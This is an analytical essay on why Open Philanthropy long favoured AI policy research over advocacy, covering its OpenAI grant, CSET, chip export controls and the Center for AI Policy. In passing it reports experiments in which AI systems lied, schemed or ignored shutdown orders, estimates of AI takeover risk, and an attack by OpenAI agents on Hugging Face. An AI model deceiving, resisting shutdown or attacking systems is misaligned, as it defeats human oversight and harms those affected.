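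Diversification may also have put the AI programme under less pressure to produce visible wins, such as a new law. Karnofsky worried that a funder working only on distant risks would never see results and so would never learn. He wanted some causes with short "feedback loops", in which success or failure shows within a few years, and he thought criminal justice and farm animal welfare already supplied them. The effect on the AI programme is an inference from how the budget worked, and no account of a particular AI grant confirms it.

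### Did the policy experience reach the AI team?

Open Philanthropy funded the domestic work partly to prepare for later policy work on other causes. It repeated this reason in 2018, saying that experienced policy staff and a record of policy grants would bring benefits across all its worldviews. Karnofsky had also hoped to learn from causes with many organisations what a "thin" cause, one with few, might eventually support.

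When the housing staff backed California YIMBY, they drew on what they had learned from statewide campaigns on criminal justice. The published accounts of the main AI policy grants contain no similar example of one programme learning from another.

The way Open Philanthropy organised its staff made such exchanges less likely. Karnofsky thought it hugely beneficial to have one person working full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, but thought the benefits of adding more people fell rapidly. He also wanted key individuals to have a lot of influence over causes and grants, as he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. What a programme funded therefore depended heavily on who ran it. Cockburn, who had supported state campaigns, mostly funded campaigners, while Muehlhauser, who came from a research institute,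 mostly funded research, training and advice.

A commenter in the Long-Term Future Fund discussion called this a blind spot, and wrote that neither of the two people who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy had worked in government or for a policy organisation. Someone from the fund replied that grantmakers with policy backgrounds might not be keener on policy projects than computer scientists are, and that being keener would not necessarily be better. The fund already had a manager, Rebecca Kagan, who had worked in federal agencies, think tanks and campaigns.

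The domestic record partly supports both sides. Cockburn's programme fits the idea that campaigners fund campaigns. Berger's work on the Fed does not, because he funded a campaign even though he and his colleagues knew they lacked expertise in monetary economics. Inexperience did not stop Open Philanthropy from funding advocacy when it believed it knew the right direction for policy.

Open Philanthropy had also lost some of its advocacy experience by the time AI became a major political subject, because Cockburn's team had moved to Just Impact a year before ChatGPT came out. But Berger stayed and became chief executive, so it could still draw on whatever he had learned from housing and the Fed.

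The culture around the funder may also have mattered. Karnofsky told MacAskill that effective altruism was heavy on philosophers, economists and programmers, which he said partly described him too, and that he wanted a broader mix. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe philanthropy on extreme AI risk as led by an elite and unusually focused on technical problems. They contrast it with the climate and animal welfare movements, which presented their subjects early on as social problems and won more public attention. Open Philanthropy's domestic staff paid for protesters to go to Jackson Hole, even though they worked in the same organisation and people with this background might prefer to fund a research centre. The difference lay more in who was available to fund, since housing and prison campaigners mostly came from outside effective altruism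 and AI specialists mostly came from inside it.

### Who was there to fund?

There were many groups to fund in criminal justice but very few in AI policy. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risks, said in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), a talk to effective altruists, that Open Philanthropy was not really sure how to build a field of people who could advise governments and companies on AI. He wanted people who understood geopolitics, global governance, the history of technology and machine learning, and he knew of no academic discipline that combined them. His grants in this area were "pretty scattered and experimental".

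He was much more confident about technical safety research. Machine learning departments already had people with the right skills, and a donor could pay for professors' time, students and workshops. Karnofsky had noticed the same gap in 2016, when he wrote that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI.

A shortage of suitable groups cannot be the whole explanation, because housing and monetary policy had the same problem. Open Philanthropy responded by helping to start California YIMBY and Employ America in those fields, and it launched CSET in AI. The shortage doesn't explain why it created advocates for housing and monetary policy but mainly researchers and advisers for AI.

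The difference arose partly because housing already had an agreed explanation of the problem and experienced volunteers whom a grant could turn into a professional lobby. In 2017, AI had no comparable volunteers and no agreed demand for advocates to make.

Dewey also had a positive reason to start with researchers. He thought things were much more likely to go well if transformative AI arrived after a lively field had existed for years, with members criticising one another's work, than if it came as a surprise when hardly anyone had made a career of thinking about it. A donor trying to change the distant future can't run several experiments and keep the one that works, but it can track whether a field is growing. Dewey did not claim to know that growth was the right aim.

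Dewey gave a documented reason for funding researchers first, and it fits what followed. Unlike a campaign group, a research centre doesn't need a demand when it opens. But Dewey's reasoning gives little indication of when the field would be large enough to start making demands.

The supply of founders may also have looked smaller than it was because of whom the funders considered safe to back. Hilton suspected that funders preferred to manage risk by backing very senior people they knew well, with perhaps 20 years of experience. He said that people who worked in policy worried more about what a project would do. They thought senior people often brought political baggage, while junior people could work without attracting attention. Bergal thought 20 years was too high a bar. Hilton was guessing about funders in general, but the choice of Matheny to run CSET fits his description.

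### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy was also unusually close to some of the companies that an AI law would regulate. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance. OpenAI had first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant.

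The staff expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. They thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on risk. They believed only OpenAI and DeepMind combined leading research, top staff and an explicit aim of building such systems. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for safety research and "intensive analysis" of the policy problems AI might cause. The staff had disagreed with OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI widely, because they thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secure, but they no longer saw a clear disagreement.

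The same document discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later became president of Anthropic, a rival AI company. Karnofsky, by then her husband, reminded listeners of the connection in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023).

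Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that the money from Open Philanthropy's grant could not have meant much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted something else. He concluded that it got an endorsement as a safety-minded venture, and called the exchange "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

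A reply in a later forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, offered a more ordinary explanation for the seat. It said that young organisations often give board seats to their major backers, and that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's leaders, had treated the seat as a friendly invitation, not as something to sell. Another reply said it was hard to show what difference any one board member makes. Neither these replies nor Hoffman's argument about validation establishes whether the relationship made Open Philanthropy less willing to fund campaigns for regulation.

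There is reason to suspect that the board seat had some influence, because a funder whose head sits on a company's board may come to see the company as the main route to safety and a law as a clumsy substitute. The grant's stated purpose fits that view, since staff expected leading laboratories to help shape policy discussions if powerful AI drew near. In 2023 Karnofsky still thought a careful AI company could do good by influencing how governments regulate AI, although he added that AI companies could also do great harm.

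The ties are less likely to be the original cause because the caution came before the OpenAI grant. Open Philanthropy had called advocacy for regulation premature in 2015, and Karnofsky gave his own reasons for caution in 2016. But the friendships may be older than the grant, so they could still have influenced his thinking.

The events of 2023 are better evidence. Karnofsky's stake in the industry had grown by then, yet he was publicly arguing for safety standards and for monitoring AI systems. Muehlhauser, still at Open Philanthropy, had proposed licences for advanced models. If loyalty to the companies had caused the earlier restraint, caution about regulation should have increased as the ties grew closer. A suspicious reader could answer that licences often protect established companies from new competitors, as Teles had pointed out about taxis in 2014. But Muehlhauser also proposed incident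 reporting, which is harder to explain that way because it would mostly burden the companies that already had powerful systems.

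## Did the restraint on AI cost anything?

American politicians turned their attention to AI within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In June 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer promised prompt legislation and Senator Josh Hawley published his principles for regulation. The Biden administration issued a wide-ranging executive order in October. By the end of the year, a bipartisan group of four senators had hosted nine "AI Insight Forums", according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.

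Few of these politicians had a detailed plan. AI policy was "still pretty virgin terrain in DC", according to a press explainer that The Lowdown Blog (2023) reposted in August, and leaders mostly offered broad ideas or asked for more study. Open Philanthropy is most likely to have missed an opportunity here by being cautious, because advocates with finished bills might have found willing sponsors.

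People had plenty of ideas for reducing AI risk. Between mid-2022 and early 2023, one researcher collected 443 of them, many from private documents. Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's AI policy specialist, published his 12 proposals in April 2023 because many people had been asking him for suggestions. Besides licences and incident reporting, he wanted independent auditors to test the most advanced models, developers to guard those models against theft, the government to track cutting-edge chips, and large data centres to have an emergency off switch. Politicians already wanted bills, but experts had only started to draft the details of most of these proposals. Muehlhauser ended by asking readers who could develop or campaign for any of them to fill in a form.

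### Why was nobody ready?

In mid-2023, a reader of an online forum for people worried about AI asked why the field had made no plans for this moment. The reader thought that in its about two decades of work on the technical problem, the field could also have trained spokespeople, written for ordinary audiences and paid for advocates in Washington.

Some of the replies blamed a lack of people. Someone who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation but got about a fifth of one junior person's time. One was a plan to reconcile people who feared catastrophe with people who worried about present harms such as bias, before their quarrel became public. Others said many in the field had expected a small group to build powerful AI suddenly, which would have left no time for politics. One researcher had expected the field's demands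 to grow gradually as more people were convinced, and said he would have wanted bigger demands ready if he had foreseen such a sudden change.

At least one person foresaw the surge of interest in 2022 and moved much of his time from technical research to public outreach. That is a single case, and someone else replied that it is easy to see in hindsight which of many possible futures to prepare for.

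Some readers rejected the complaint. One pointed to sympathetic press coverage and the British government's spending on AI safety. Another had worked in Washington for about 18 months, and knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy well and had met perhaps 100 more. Most of them had started before 2022. Open Philanthropy had helped build that group through CSET and its fellowship, so in 2023 Washington had people who understood the subject, but few had a bill to promote.

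### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe tried to measure this imbalance in 2025. He directed the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. He searched public websites and LinkedIn profiles for people who worked on AI governance at American organisations, and sorted them by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research staff, and government relations associates, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided the time of managers and support staff according to what their organisation did.

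Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out government employees, technical safety researchers, most professors and students, and groups that mainly recruit people or raise money.

He did not publish his list of names, so his judgements are hard to check, and he had an interest in the result because most of the large funders in AI safety had turned his group down. Some of his exclusions, such as the 22 staff of the research organisation Epoch AI, made the imbalance look smaller. Excluding the 10 people at his own group made it look larger. If all 10 had counted as advocates, the ratio would have been about 3.1. The imbalance would remain after changes like these, but the count describes 2025, two years after the period in which Open Philanthropy's restraint mattered most.

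Green-Lowe argued that the ratio should be reversed. A surveyor is very useful to a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two would get more done if the surveyor picked up a hammer. Research on AI policy likewise does good mainly by helping advocates, so a field with few advocates gains little from more research.

The comparison assumes that the builders know what to build, and Muehlhauser had held back because he didn't. Green-Lowe argued that such deep uncertainty makes sense only when a field is new. By 2025, he thought, everyone should accept that a company must satisfy someone other than its chief executive, such as an insurer, an auditor or a regulator, before it releases a billion-dollar model. He cited experiments in which AI systems had lied, schemed or ignored orders to shut down. That makes a good case for 2025, but Open Philanthropy had no such experiments when it was choosing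 grants in 2018.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed in 2025. In two years it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached over 150 of them. The center also drafted a full licensing law, with independent auditors and emergency powers, and smaller bills on cybersecurity and whistleblowers. Congressional offices accepted its edits to three draft bills, one of which made safety officials more financially independent.

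A former employee who wrote about the closure said nobody really knew how much the group had achieved. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. Several people who knew the funders told the employee that these failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy, and the employee partly came to agree.

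The employee still thought funders set the bar too high. Only about 2.5% of the money for AI safety, roughly $20 million out of $800 million a year, seemed to go to direct advocacy, though the true share could have been anywhere from 1% to 15%. At the time, Open Philanthropy's published grants included one to a lobbying group of this kind, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a separate donor, had backed several, including the Center for AI Policy.

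The closure of one badly run group is weak evidence about how funders treated advocacy as a whole. It is better evidence of how few groups were doing this work. The former employee knew of no other group still working on detailed laws strong enough to reduce the danger substantially. Housing reform in California, by contrast, would have continued even if one lobby had failed, because other organisations were working on the same bills.

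### Is political will the bottleneck?

The head of CeSIA, a think tank that briefs officials on AI, took the critics' case further in the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. According to the essay, researchers already know many useful precautions, but companies don't adopt them because nobody requires them to. Officials don't require this because most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, 32 discussed biological risks and one contained the word "takeover". The European Commission's senior staff held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society.

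The essay cites Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, on how much political will could reduce the risk of AI takeover. He guessed that the risk was about 45% with today's level of effort and about 7% under a strong international agreement, though he later thought the reduction would be smaller. No lobbying group could have produced such an agreement alone.

Some of the essay's other evidence supports its case less well. About 40 members of Congress have now publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of it, up from a handful in early 2023. The number has doubled roughly every five and a half months while advocates have remained few, which suggests that progress in AI itself attracts much of the attention. The essay also criticizes the United States for still not requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders for dangerous sequences. People have long advocated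 this fairly cheap measure, and the government's own AI action plan mentions it, so a clear proposal with persistent supporters can evidently still fail to become law.

### The case for working quietly

Muehlhauser defended the quieter approach in 2024, arguing that most concrete progress on the worst risks had come from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples were the international network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, US export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research.

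He called a lack of political will the greatest barrier to action, as the head of CeSIA did two years later. He wanted people who believed that superintelligent AI would kill everyone to say so loudly and often, but he thought public argument could have only a limited effect while the evidence was unclear and AI had caused few deaths.

Anton Leicht, who works for an independent think tank on AI policy, thought advocates had done too much too soon in the two years after ChatGPT. He wrote in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht 2024) that California's SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most advanced models, had failed and left an organised opposition that would assemble faster next time. Warnings about AI-made pathogens had damaged advocates' credibility when early tests found limited danger. Rules against future harms, he argued, also impose burdens immediately, while their benefits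 come later and are hard to see. He would have preferred advocates to spend those years building up the safety institutes, which gained expertise and met little resistance.

Leicht conceded that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities appear suddenly, without smaller accidents to warn people first. His fear about the next bill also proved too pessimistic in California, where SB 53, a narrower successor to SB 1047, became law in September 2025. SB 1047's defeat may even have helped by showing legislators which parts to drop.

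Most of the quiet successes on Muehlhauser's list are easy to undo. Companies can rewrite their policies, and a new president can cancel an executive order, as Donald Trump did with Biden's. A law is harder to pass but usually lasts longer.

### Did CSET bring about the chip controls?

The export controls are the most important American example on Muehlhauser's list, and Open Philanthropy's largest AI policy grantee had studied the subject closely. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration barred leading American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best chips for AI, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* describes. The administration also restricted sales of the equipment needed to make such chips.

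CSET's research covered many of the same topics. Its paper *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* described how heavily China's high-technology industries relied on imported chips, and how the existing controls worked. Officials kept lists of restricted goods, uses and buyers, and decided on licences case by case. CSET also warned that the United States would lose an important source of leverage over China if companies started making chipmaking equipment abroad instead.

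The closest link is Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had by then left to work for the government. According to *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, he and his colleague Tarun Chhabra had breakfast with Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, and told him that they were planning something big and would need his help. The administration announced the controls about six months later.

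But many powerful people wanted something similar. The first Trump administration had already acted against the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei, as Chhabra recalled in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible, and both parties in Congress welcomed the controls. The government also did not follow all of CSET's advice. Two of the centre's experts had proposed a new international system of controls to reduce the pressure on the United States to act alone, but the government acted first and then persuaded other countries to join.

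Some controls on chips for China would therefore probably have come without CSET. The centre plausibly made them come sooner and fit the supply chain better, because it had worked out where China depended on others and its former director took part in the decisions. That would be a large effect for a think tank, and it required no campaign. But it relied on the Commerce Department's existing legal power to restrict exports. Nobody in government had a similar power to license AI models, so the same method could not have produced most of what Muehlhauser proposed the following spring.

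It is also unclear how much good the controls did. They set off a cycle of retaliation in which China restricted exports of critical minerals, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* recounts that in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made chip much more advanced than the controls were meant to allow.

Muehlhauser wrote in April 2023 that the controls had pros and cons. One advantage he saw was that limits on equipment would keep the world's chip supply chain in one piece, so that later safety rules could apply to all of it. By 2024 he was counting the controls as progress. So Open Philanthropy's own specialist had doubted the value of even the clearest policy success near its network six months after it happened.

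### How the funder's position has moved

Muehlhauser's 12 ideas were personal, but they were a change from 2020, when he had no list to offer. He thought the United States generally over-regulates, but made an exception for AI because half the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. He also sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares.

In 2024 Muehlhauser answered complaints that Open Philanthropy avoided conservative groups. Good Ventures had told his team that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, but that after years of searching he had found only a few projects that were good enough. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so its reluctance would discourage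 founders. Muehlhauser said that figure was wrong for his team. He had also given a shortage of good projects as the reason for slow spending in 2021.

By 2025 Open Philanthropy's leaders were willing to name bills among the work they found valuable. Berger and Oehlsen listed SB 53 and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a bipartisan federal proposal. They had funded some, but not all, of the kinds of work on their list. They were still sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks, and often found rules aimed at smaller harms too restrictive. This scepticism fits the organisation's general view of regulation. Another of its announcements blamed even well-intentioned regulation for scarcity and slower progress. Frazier, a fellow in AI law at the University of Texas, quoted it and said the words could have come from the Republican platform.

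Cari Tuna now argues for regulating AI early. In Forbes India's *Change agents*, published in late 2025, she compares AI with nuclear energy, which the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. She thinks more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented those accidents and left the industry more room to grow. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that early rules would hold AI back, whereas Tuna argues that a lack of them might. According to the same article, the couple's grants now support policy advocacy and even lobbying.

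In September 2026 Coefficient Giving was advertising for people to start ambitious projects on AI safety. Its *Project Tailwind* tells potential founders that "critical, unsolved problems" have no owner. Technical work still receives large sums. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

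Stan also reported that the next wave of funding for AI safety depends on AI companies going public. Tuna and Moskovitz moved their stake in Anthropic, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel the appearance of a conflict of interest. But if much of the field's future funding comes from the success of AI companies, AI safety advocates will depend on donors who got rich from the companies the advocates want to regulate.

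### What could earlier advocacy have achieved?

Housing reform offers a rough idea of how long advocacy takes. Some grantees had sponsored a modest California law within two years of Open Philanthropy's first housing grants in 2015. A more ambitious law allowing apartments near transit stops took seven years. A bill failed in 2018, the year California YIMBY received its first grant, and SB 79 passed in 2025. Applying the same intervals to AI gives these dates.

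| AI advocacy begins | Modest law after two years | Ambitious law after seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2018 | 2023 |
| 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
| 2020 | 2022 | 2027 |

On this schedule, only a campaign that started in 2016 would have been due to win an ambitious law by the time governments turned to AI. Even that is optimistic, because housing campaigners started with voters who already complained about rent, and hardly any voters were complaining about advanced AI in 2016. A modest law in 2018 or 2020 seems unlikely for the same reason.

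Once politicians were interested, though, AI legislation moved faster than housing legislation. California passed SB 53 about a year after the defeat of SB 1047. If advocates had tested a bill like SB 53 on legislators before ChatGPT's release, the state might have passed it in 2023 or 2024. A reasonable guess is that earlier work could have brought state laws forward by one or two years. That might have mattered more than it sounds, because advocates who were ready in early 2023 would have faced less opposition. Berger and Oehlsen noted in 2025 that AI's economic importance had created new, well-financed opposition to many safety efforts.

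The prospects in Congress were worse. Green-Lowe was not especially optimistic that it would pass his proposals quickly, and mainly wanted them ready for a crisis. In Green-Lowe's view, Biden's executive order would have required companies to report safety test results but would not have stopped them from releasing a model that did badly. Better preparation might have improved the order, but Trump would probably have repealed a stronger one too.

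Drafting bills in advance would have been cheap and fairly safe. California YIMBY received about $5.7 million in all, less than 6% of what Open Philanthropy committed to CSET. For a similar sum, a few lawyers and former congressional aides could have spent the years before 2023 turning modest ideas such as incident reporting into finished bills and asking members of both parties what they would support. Campaigning could have waited until a funder was more confident that the bills would help, and an unused draft could not have driven research abroad.
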